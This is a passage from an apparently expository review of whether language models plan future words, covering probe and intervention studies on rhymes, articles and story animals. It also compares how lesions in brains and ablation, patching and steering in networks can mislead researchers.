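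Researchers should report both how much an intervention changes the odds of an action and how often the system takes the action that its look-ahead supports. Jenner and colleagues measured the first for a selected group of positions. They kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their sample can't show how often Leela plays the move that its look-ahead supports.

The same distinction matters when a system makes a mistake. Look-ahead was active in most of the forgotten puzzles, so a wrong move does not show that Leela failed to look ahead. Similarly, replay of the goal did not predict whether the rats in the eight-arm maze would choose correctly, but it could still have had an influence that something else outweighed.

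## Do language models use the future words they encode?

In the chess puzzles, removing the look-ahead changed the probability of a move even when the chosen move stayed the same. For some time, it was unclear whether the future words that language models encode affected their output at all, because most of the evidence came from probes.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small probes on the activity of models that had read a prompt but had not yet written a word. The probes predicted several features of the coming answer, such as its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, and the animal it would introduce into a story. The probes also did better than chance on prompts from a different dataset. Dong and colleagues call this "response planning", and under their definition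 any non-trivial success by a probe establishes it. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the encoded information influences the answer.

The prompt could explain much of the probes' success. A hard maths problem needs more steps than an easy one, and a story that opens in a forest is more likely to mention an owl than a goldfish. Dong and colleagues compared their probes with random guessing, not with a probe trained on the text of the prompt, so they did not rule out this explanation.

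### Replacing the activity that predicts an animal

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested the story-animal result causally. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Of 1,000 stories, they kept those in which the model chose one of its four most common animals, which usually left at least 600 stories. In Llama-3-8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, a probe on the last position of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. The scores were near 0.6 in two of the Qwen3 models and below 0.5 in the others.

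They then paired each prompt with a donor prompt for which the model had written about a different animal. They copied the donor's activity at the last position into the original prompt, in every layer at once. This activity included whatever the probe had read, so if that information determined the animal, the model should have written about the donor's animal. In every model they patched, this happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and the animal did not change in over 70 per cent. Some of the successes may have been coincidence, since a model that changed its animal 30 per cent of the time and picked at random among the other three common ones would choose the donor's animal in 10 per cent of cases.

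Hanna and Ameisen note that the patch worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models they tested, than in the Qwen3 models. They add that several features may contribute to the choice of animal, in which case an experimenter would have to change them all. Since the patch replaced everything at the last position, any other contributing features must lie elsewhere in the prompt, such as on the words of the story. The experiment therefore shows that the probed activity rarely determines the choice of animal by itself, though it may still influence it. The experiment also tested only one of the features that Dong and colleagues decoded.

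Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models prepare for an animal at all. One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", and the words before "fox" would have suited a mouse or a squirrel just as well.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen propose two causal conditions in place of decodability. In *forward planning*, a representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce that word or concept later than the next token. In *backward planning*, the representation also causes the model to produce words that lead up to that word or concept. A representation of "Austin" after "The capital of Texas" would count as forward planning if it caused the model to write "Austin" later, but probably not as backward planning, because the model can write "is" without representing the capital. Like the tests for a causally represented plan, neither condition requires the model to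 search or to evaluate what it has planned.

Their main test uses the choice between "a" and "an". A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun but depends on it, so the model has to take account of a word it has not yet written. They made 458 such descriptions of professions and objects and tested Qwen3 models of different sizes on them. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", which is more common in English. The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that required it.

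To find the mechanism, they used *transcoders*, separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a small number of active features, each ideally responding to one concept. At the word "is", before the article, the largest of these models often had active features for "accountant". These fed into later features that make "an" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen then intervened on the features for the upcoming noun. When a model had chosen the correct article, setting these features to zero made that article less likely. When a model had chosen the wrong article, multiplying them by five made the correct one much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that often chose wrongly. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an". We would expect this if "a" is the model's default and the noun features matter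 mainly when the model has to produce "an" instead.

The noun features might have promoted "an" directly, for example because "accountant" and "an" have similar representations at the output. In that case, the model would not need a mechanism to match the article to the noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the noun features again but froze all other features, so that only the noun features' direct influence could reach the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features now hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore passes through intermediate features, such as those that promote "an".

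Perhaps the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression, so choosing "an" would just be starting to write it. That is less plausible for another of the paper's tasks, in which some dogs leave and the model has to write "there is 1" or "there are 3". The interventions worked there too, at least when the answer was "is". This task also shows that a model can encode a later word without using it, since small models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog".

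A test in Chinese comes closer to replacing the future word a model encodes. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the coming noun in one sentence and inserted those from another, using ten sentences in every combination. The measure word changed to suit the inserted noun in up to 52 per cent of cases, and it changed more often in larger models. Direct effects accounted for about half of this, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models had few features for the coming noun and the interventions had little effect.

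These experiments support backward planning over a distance of one word. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* describes similar research at the AI company Anthropic. In a comment on it, one of the researchers gives "An astronomer" as an example of the same behaviour and calls it "very, very small scale planning". A representation of a later word also does not always change the words before it. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted noun features in the middle of unrelated stories, the models often produced the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it.

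### The rabbit couplet

Preparing further ahead is useful in rhyming poetry, because the last word of a line has to rhyme and fit what comes before it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second line.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The rhyme sound stayed the same, but the last word and the words leading up to it changed. Inserting a feature for "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it", made the model end its line with "green". The insertion worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 other poems, inserting "rabbit"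 or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. It also tests content, because the researchers added a representation of one particular word and the model wrote a line that ended in it. But they found features for the coming word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some features, or the model may not always prepare its rhymes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, add that the detailed evidence comes from a small number of examples in a single closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments.

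The features for "rabbit" and "habit" could represent rival candidates, as in a search. Alternatively, the sound of "grab it" could activate both features, with the stronger one determining which word the model writes. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports that, in several tasks, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) decoded correct continuations that a model did not go on to use. *Before the Choice* offers three possible explanations for such results. The model may have worked out the alternatives at the time, it may encode only relations in its input that imply them, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them.

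### How common is planning for a rhyme?

Three groups have looked for similar behaviour in open-weight models, whose internal activity anyone can examine, and have reached different conclusions.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They grouped first lines by ten rhyme sounds, such as "-ight" and "-ain", and averaged a model's activity at one position over 85 lines for each sound. To push the model from one rhyme to another, they added

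steering vector = 1.5 × (average for new rhyme − average for original rhyme)

at that single position as the model read a new first line. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. The words before the rhyme changed as well. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

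Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious about Qwen3. They generated 985 first lines on 43 topics, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60 per cent of them with an exact rhyme. At the end of the first line, they suppressed features for its rhyme sound and boosted features from another couplet. The two largest models they steered switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. By their definition, this is forward planning, but they found little backward planning, because the altered lines did not clearly make the new rhyme easier to reach.

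Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared decoding and causal use at the line break. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word a model would write, on average about eight tokens later. In the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B), the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a predictor based only on word frequency.

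The causal test used five pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The researchers replaced a model's activity at one position with activity from the other prompt in the pair, generated 20 completions for each pair, and counted how many rhymed with the other prompt's word. The table shows the percentages when they replaced the activity in every layer at once.

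| Model | Rhyme word replaced (%) | Line break replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the future rhyme was easy to decode from activity at the line break, but changing that activity had almost no effect on the rhyme. Replacing activity at the line break had a strong effect in only one of the 14 models tested this way, Gemma-3-27B.

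Ma and Rui also replaced one layer at a time in Gemma-3-27B. Changing the rhyme word worked in early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30, when changing the line break began to work. Changing the line break had its largest effect at layer 33, where 63 per cent of completions took the new rhyme. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because there were only five pairs of prompts and their individual rates ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Steering with averages from many more lines gave the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on those five pairs alone.

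Much of this transfer depends on five attention heads that move information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads carried between the two positions produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of completions. Doing the same with five randomly chosen heads had no effect.

### The rhyme word or the line break

The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Maar and colleagues also found that steering the rhyme word worked in every model, while steering the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. However, for each model and pair of rhymes, they used whichever position and layer worked best, and they counted success at either position as forward planning. Ma and Rui looked for a position after the rhyme word where the plan forms, and concluded that most models keep using the rhyme word itself.

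Size alone does not explain which models use the line break. Gemma-2-9B uses it, but Llama-3.1-70B does not, despite having nearly eight times as many parameters. Ma and Rui did not test the Gemma 2 family, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the design of the Gemma models, their training or something else.

A failed edit at the line break also doesn't rule out that activity there contributes to the choice of rhyme. The original rhyme word is still in the prompt, and the model can attend to it, so the edit tests only whether activity at the line break can override that word. If a model uses both positions but gives more weight to the word, changing only the line break might never change the rhyme.

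Ma and Rui raise the opposite worry about Gemma-3-27B. The model might normally ignore activity at the line break, which might affect the rhyme only when an experimenter has inserted something there. The layer-by-layer results are evidence against this. Once changes to the rhyme word stop affecting the rhyme, the later layers must be getting it from somewhere else, and changes at the line break take effect in those layers.

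### A plan or a constraint?

Suppose a model improvises, writing the second line without taking the rhyme into account until the last word. It then finds "fright" in the first line and picks a word that rhymes with it. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "fright" to one of "fear", the model will instead rhyme with "fear" and end its line with "appear". The edit changes the constraint that the model later looks up, much as retyping the prompt would. The model would meet the forward condition even though it had chosen no word in advance.

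An edit to the rhyme word is poor evidence of a plan if the researcher examines only the final rhyme, because the model could retrieve the rhyme sound just before the line ends. Qwen3 seems to work partly in this way. Hanna and Ameisen found features that signal that a line is about to end and make the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its rhyme sound. When they boosted these features early in the second line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

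Evidence of a plan has to come from the words before the rhyme. These words may change with the rhyme because the model is using the rhyme sound before it needs to produce it, or because steering has changed the subject matter, as it could in the story experiment. For example, a vector made from lines that end in "-ight" might push the model towards writing about darkness and stars without making it prepare for a rhyme.

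Maar and colleagues therefore also tested whether the new words help the model reach the rhyme. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word, and had the model complete them without seeing the first line. One such line, "And stood for years, enduring every", had originally ended in "trick". If the model had prepared for that sound, it should produce it again more often than chance, even without a first line to rhyme with. All 23 models did. When they repeated the test on steered lines, the models reached the new rhyme almost as often as they had reached the original rhyme in unsteered lines. A shared topic could still explain part of this result.

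In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer the models towards the new rhyme. They supplied either the second line written under steering or the original one, each without its last word. The models reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, but steering was already pushing them towards the new sound, which may have hidden any effect of the wording. When steering stopped, the models returned to the original rhyme in nearly all cases from the original line, but in only about 60 per cent from the altered one. This suggests that the wording mattered somewhat, though the comparison favours the original lines because the researchers had kept only couplets that originally rhymed.

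The two tests therefore set different standards. Maar and colleagues compared the models with chance, while Hanna and Ameisen looked for an advantage of one line over another when the model already had strong information about the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also used an average over 85 lines, which captures everything that distinguishes one rhyme from another, while Hanna and Ameisen searched for individual rhyme features, a method that misses many of them.

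Both groups found signs of preparation over a few words. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of the steering effect in four couplets to two attention heads. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect word choice only at certain points, usually near the end. The steered and unsteered versions of the four couplets began to differ two to five words before the end of the line. In one couplet, one version ended in "every trick" and the other in "sun and rain".

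Hanna and Ameisen found features in larger Qwen3 models that promote a specific word slightly before it appears, such as "night" during the phrase "in the night". When they boosted such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes built a suitable phrase around the word. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the preceding words to fit it. These models may retrieve the rhyme a little before the end of a line and produce a closing phrase that fits it, without shaping the whole line.

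The rabbit couplet is stronger evidence of a plan because the researchers manipulated the model's representations of specific words. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "was a powerful habit" instead of "was like a starving rabbit". The line still had to rhyme with "grab it", so a change of constraint cannot explain the difference. When they introduced "green", the model ended its line with that word, which would not be expected if it were only looking up a rhyme.

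In a different task, Maar and colleagues used questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and steered the models at the question mark from one noun towards the other. The answer shifted, and the preceding article shifted with it between "an" and "a" in all 23 models. The edit may have changed the model's representation of the question's topic rather than an answer it had already chosen. Either way, information about the noun must have influenced the choice of article before the model wrote the noun. Shifting the proportion of articles is also easier than choosing "an" reliably, which the smallest Qwen3 models could not do.

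### A stricter definition

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set stricter conditions for calling a representation a plan. The representation must promote a specific later token that does not appear in the prompt. Suppressing it must change the next token, change at least one token between the next token and the later one, and remove the later token from the output. If a representation of the later token matters only immediately before the model writes that token, they call the process improvisation.

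By this definition, changing a rhyme sound is not enough to show planning. Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features that met their definition at any point in the line before "habit". The features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, when cues about its sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". So the model found a good rhyme by improvising, although Maar and colleagues report planning in models half its size. The improvising result comes from a single couplet, and the method behind it examines only features that one set of auxiliary networks could detect.

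They also applied the definition to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. The model planned in 13, improvised in 11, and was classified as neither in the rest. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The correct program needs a comma after the name of the list, followed by an instruction that contains "1". Features that promote "1" were active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.

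That fits the idea that the model writes the comma because it is going to write "1". But suppressing any feature that the comma depends on would change the program, and "1" would probably disappear along with the rest of the instruction. The third requirement therefore adds little once the first two hold. Inserting a feature for "0" and checking whether the model sorts by the first element would be a better test of content. Nainani and colleagues do guard against some mistakes by withholding a label when the later token already appears in the prompt or when suppression makes the output nonsensical.

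Their stricter definition can also miss plans. A model might select a rhyme at the line break but begin the next line with "The" whichever rhyme it selected. Suppressing the representation of the rhyme would then leave the next token unchanged, so the representation would not meet the definition at that position, even if it shaped everything after the first word. It might still meet the definition later in the line, because the researchers repeat the test for each token.

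Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Without it, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the tasks in which the tuned model improvised but only 7 of the 13 in which the tuned model planned. In one failure, the untuned model had features for two competing continuations of a formula, and suppressing the features for the wrong one led it to the correct answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans that the model could already form.

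### The same couplet in a larger model

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, re-examined the rabbit couplet using Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activity pattern in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from the description. The descriptions of activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. Anthropic concludes in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, that Opus 4.6 plans in advance to end its rhyme with "rabbit".

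The descriptions alone are another form of decoding, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that they can contain invented details. They therefore edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into activity and used the difference between them to steer the model, only at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. In one case, the model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

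The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the edit did not produce a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be lost in the conversion into words and back.

The result is also harder to interpret than the insertion of "green" in Haiku. The edit replaced two words that rhyme with "grab it" with two that rhyme with each other, so it may have changed the target rhyme sound as well as the target word. If it did change the sound, we would expect "mouse" and "house" to be about equally common, and they were. Changing only "rabbit" to "habit" in the description would keep the rhyme sound fixed and show whether Opus 4.6 had selected a particular word.

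## How can an intervention mislead, in a brain or in a network?

Causal tests are stronger evidence than decoding, but an intervention usually changes more than the researcher intended. Light that silences cells in a rat's hippocampus also deprives other regions of their usual input, and a vector added to one layer of a language model passes through every later layer. Behaviour may then change even though the system does not normally use the targeted activity (a *false positive*), or stay the same even though the system does normally use it (a *false negative*).

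Lesions in brains roughly correspond to ablation in neural networks, closed-loop disruption to patching, and stimulation to steering. Each method can lead researchers to see a causal role that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

| Method | How it can cause a false positive | How it can cause a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion or silencing (brain) | It damages neighbouring tissue or upsets healthy regions downstream | Other regions take over the function |
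| Ablation (network) | Later layers receive activity unlike any in normal use | Later components compensate at once |
| Closed-loop disruption (brain) | The pulse does more than interrupt the event | The equipment detects the event late or misses it |
| Activation patching (network) | The patch opens a pathway that is normally inactive | Other copies of the information outweigh the patched one |
| Stimulation (brain) | The current also affects cells and fibres beyond the target | The stimulated cells have opposing effects |
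| Steering (network) | A strong push changes behaviour whatever its content | The vector is in the wrong layer or misses part of the representation |

### Sudden silencing can disturb healthy circuits

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) showed in rats and songbirds that temporary silencing can mislead because the brain has little time to reorganise. This is also why temporary silencing seems safer than a permanent lesion.

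*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* explains the songbird result. Silencing one forebrain region impaired the birds' behaviour, but the cause could be a change in a second region that normally received input from the first. The behaviour recovered once the second region had adjusted its activity, even in birds with permanent lesions of the first region. The recovery was not immediate, and *this week in neuroblunders optogenetics* (Neurocritic, 2015) quotes a passage saying that some of the first songs after the lesion were severely degraded.

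Suppose a neuron fires when its total input exceeds 12. Region A supplies a constant 10, and region B supplies a signal that varies between 0 and 5, so the neuron fires whenever B's signal exceeds 2. If an experimenter silences A, the total never reaches 12 and the neuron stops firing, even though all the information came from B. If the neuron's threshold then falls to 2 over the following days, it will respond to B exactly as before.

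In this example, A has a *permissive* role, because it keeps the neuron working, while B has an *instructive* role, because it supplies the information. The hippocampus may have had a permissive role in the start-box experiment. Silencing CA1 may have disrupted another region that stores or chooses the destination, and only the allocentric rats may have needed that region. Watkins de Jong and colleagues (2023) point out that most researchers who manipulate the hippocampus with light do not record neurons outside the illuminated area, so they could easily miss such effects.

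An animal may recover from a permanent lesion because its behaviour never depended directly on the damaged region, or because another region has taken over, so recovery alone doesn't show whether the behaviour normally depends on that region. Lesions can also exaggerate a region's role. *A robust role for motor cortex* notes that older surgical methods often damaged deeper structures or cut nerve fibres passing through the target, and that researchers developed toxins that kill cells but spare those fibres.

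### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A patch can change a network's behaviour in exactly the way a researcher predicts, even though the network does not normally use the patched activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

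output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The first unit reflects the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. The third unit alone determines the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in activity from a run with an input of 5, where the values were (5, 0, 5). The researcher patches only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from the first unit, which differs by 4, but the patch splits that difference equally between the first two units. Each rises by 2, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

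Patching this direction changes the output only because the patch activates a unit that is inactive in every normal run. The direction still seems to pass the test for causal use, because a probe could read the input perfectly from it and the output changes just as its content predicts.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to the other person. The researchers trained a direction in one layer to control the model's information about which name came first, and patched it to make the model choose the wrong name. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Replacing the layer's entire activity increased the preference for the right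 name by 8 per cent. They even found a working direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

They also found a direction that passed these checks in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, so on average the model now preferred the wrong name. The reduction was similar when they removed the part of the direction that the most relevant later components could not read (127.5 per cent) and when they replaced the whole stream at that position (123.6 per cent).

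Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider these results discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They also show that removing the disconnected part of a direction is an unreliable test. In the tiny network, even the third unit's direction has a disconnected part, because certain changes to the second and third units cancel out in the output. Removing that part leaves only 20 per cent of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the third unit, even though the network uses it to produce the output.

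Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the direction changed the model's choice in only 4.2 per cent of cases. A large percentage reduction in preference can be a tiny change in probability, for example from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters, because several components usually contribute to a choice and three effects of this size would be enough to reverse it.

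Replacing the whole layer gives more convincing evidence, because it doesn't depend on dividing a direction into parts. All the new activity came from a normal run, so if the model usually got the order of the names from this layer, the replacement should have had some effect in the expected direction. Wu and colleagues also found hardly any information about name order in that layer. So the two groups largely agree about what the layer does, but disagree about how to describe a direction that works there.

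Researchers who test for a plan by steering along one direction should also replace the whole component thought to contain the plan, as Ma and Rui did when they replaced all the activity at the line break of a couplet. Steering along a probe's direction for a future rhyme or route could work through a dormant pathway, so a successful result is more convincing if the larger replacement works too.

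### Activity that never occurs naturally

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often create activity that the network would never produce by itself. A dormant pathway is one example of this problem, which can arise even when every value comes from a normal run. Suppose the values of two units, plotted as a point, normally stay within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Combining the first unit's value from the first run with the second unit's value from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

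The same problem can affect steering with the difference between two averages, the method Maar and colleagues used for rhymes. In Grant and colleagues' example, inputs of class A produce the activity (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). A later unit fires only when the sum of the first two values exceeds the sum of the last two, which never happens in normal use. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B pattern gives

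(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

The first two values now add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the unit fires, and this unit alone makes the network output "A". The steering works, but it doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

Grant and colleagues tested three widely used methods, including steering with averages, and found such departures from normal activity in all three. They don't conclude that the earlier findings are wrong. A departure may be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and whether it matters depends on the claim. An unnatural edit can still show that a direction is able to control behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the direction normally does so.

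Unnatural activity may also have no visible effect in one context and change behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers report how far their edits depart from normal activity and repeat the edits in different contexts. Strong edits need particular care. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied noun features by five, and Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. Random vectors of the same size are a useful control, but they may not activate the same hidden pathway as the vector under test. In Sokoban, random vectors also sometimes succeeded by driving the player off its usual route.

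Interventions in brains can recruit dormant activity too. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which Trouche and colleagues tagged the 6 per cent of CA1 cells that had been active where animals received cocaine. When the researchers silenced these cells with light, previously quiet CA1 cells became active and formed a different map of the place. The animals then lost their preference for the place. Silencing alone can't show whether this happened because the old map was gone or because a new one had replaced it. If researchers silence replay of a maze's left arm, they should check what the hippocampus represents instead.

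### How completely and selectively do edits work?

An edit to a planned route should change that route and leave everything else alone. Canby and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose a way to measure this. *Completeness* is the degree to which an edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* is the degree to which it leaves other properties unchanged. (This differs from the selectivity of a probe, which compares its accuracy on real and random labels.) They combine the two as

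reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is 0. An edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.67.

Improving one of the two measures tends to worsen the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful edit may remove more of the target property but also cause more collateral damage. If behaviour then changes, researchers can't tell whether the removal or the damage is responsible. After a weak edit, behaviour may stay the same only because much of the target property has survived.

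*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four methods on two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. The paper's own method achieved perfect completeness and was more reliable than the others in all but one set of tests, where an older method was more selective. So the trade-off may be less severe than it first appeared, at least in these tests.

However, these scores come from separate probes, so they measure what the probes can decode after the edit. A perfect score does not show that the network reads the edited activity in the same way. The measures would still be useful in Sokoban, where researchers could check, for example, whether editing one box's route also changed the decoded routes of the other three.

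### Brains recover and networks repair themselves

Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, found that a real effect can fade quickly. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. On half the trials, light suppressed a small cluster of neurons that responded most to one direction. This made the monkeys choose that direction less often, but the bias weakened over tens of minutes within each session. It also largely disappeared when the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that later stages of processing changed how they used this area's signals.

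The effect also depended on how well the suppression worked. Activity in the cluster fell by 33 per cent on average, but the drop varied widely, and the bias was clear only when activity fell by more than about 45 per cent. The team recorded the neurons while suppressing them, so they could separate strongly suppressed trials from the rest. To check that they were not just selecting trials on which the neurons were already quiet, they sorted trials without light in the same way and found a much smaller effect that was not significant.

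*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar recovery in four monkeys after LIP was inactivated on one side of the brain. The monkeys' decisions were biased at first, but the bias disappeared while LIP was still inactive. The weak effect of silencing LIP in the earlier experiment is therefore not strong evidence that the region plays no part in decisions.

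Two regions may also be able to do the same job. *Methods matter* gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both help produce rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either one impairs these movements only temporarily, but damage to both has a lasting effect. A researcher who tested the regions one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

Language models can compensate even faster. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer increased its contribution. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda found such *self-repair* after removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt, though it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

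Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms of self-repair. First, the model rescales its activity before producing an output, so removing one contribution can make the others larger. Second, a few neurons normally cancel part of what an attention head contributes, and they cancel less when the head is removed. Neither mechanism requires learning. A neuroscientist can try to measure an effect before the brain adapts, but self-repair happens in the same pass as the ablation. Network researchers can instead freeze the later components at their original values, as Hanna and Ameisen did when they measured the direct influence of noun features.

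Information spread over many components causes similar problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a language model get a fact wrong. Wu and colleagues trained a direction to control GPT-2's information about name order in a single attention head of the most important layer. Patching it never produced the predicted answer, whichever head they used. Patching the combined output of the layer's attention heads produced the predicted answer in about 48 per cent of cases, and patching the residual stream after the layer did so in about 70 per cent.

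A plan could be spread just as widely. This may be why replacing a model's activity at one position in a story prompt rarely changed which animal the model introduced next.

### What makes a null result informative?

If an intervention has no effect, researchers need evidence that it could have had one. The most direct evidence is a *positive control*, a case in which the same intervention does change behaviour. The study of ripple disruption in trained rats lacked one. Ma and Rui had one in Qwen3-32B, where replacing the rhyme word usually changed the rhyme. This makes their failure to change it at the line break stronger evidence than it would be alone.

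Researchers also have to show that they changed the target. In a brain, this means recording the cells during the intervention, as Fetsch and colleagues did. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a trade-off in which silencing beyond a region's borders can exaggerate its importance, but leaving part of it active may preserve the behaviour. In a network, a researcher knows exactly which numbers changed but still has to check that the edit removed or replaced the relevant information. Using a second probe and testing other layers and positions can help.

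The experiment must also have enough statistical power. Suppose an animal chooses correctly on 75 per cent of normal trials and disruption lowers this to 65 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of trials needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.75 − 0.65)² ≈ 325

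Detecting a drop to 55 per cent would take only about 85 trials per condition. These figures assume independent trials, and trials from the same animal usually aren't independent, so a real experiment would need more. Large samples from a network can mislead in the same way, because we learn less about a model from 20 completions of one prompt than from single completions of 20 different prompts.

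A null result that meets all these requirements shows that the behaviour doesn't depend on the targeted activity under the conditions of the test, but the intact system may still use that activity. *The Hydra Effect* raises the question of whether to attribute a language model's output to the layer that normally contributes to it or to the layers that compensate when that layer is disabled. To rule out a contribution from the targeted activity, researchers would have to disable the likely substitutes as well.

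### What happens when the lesions are perfect?

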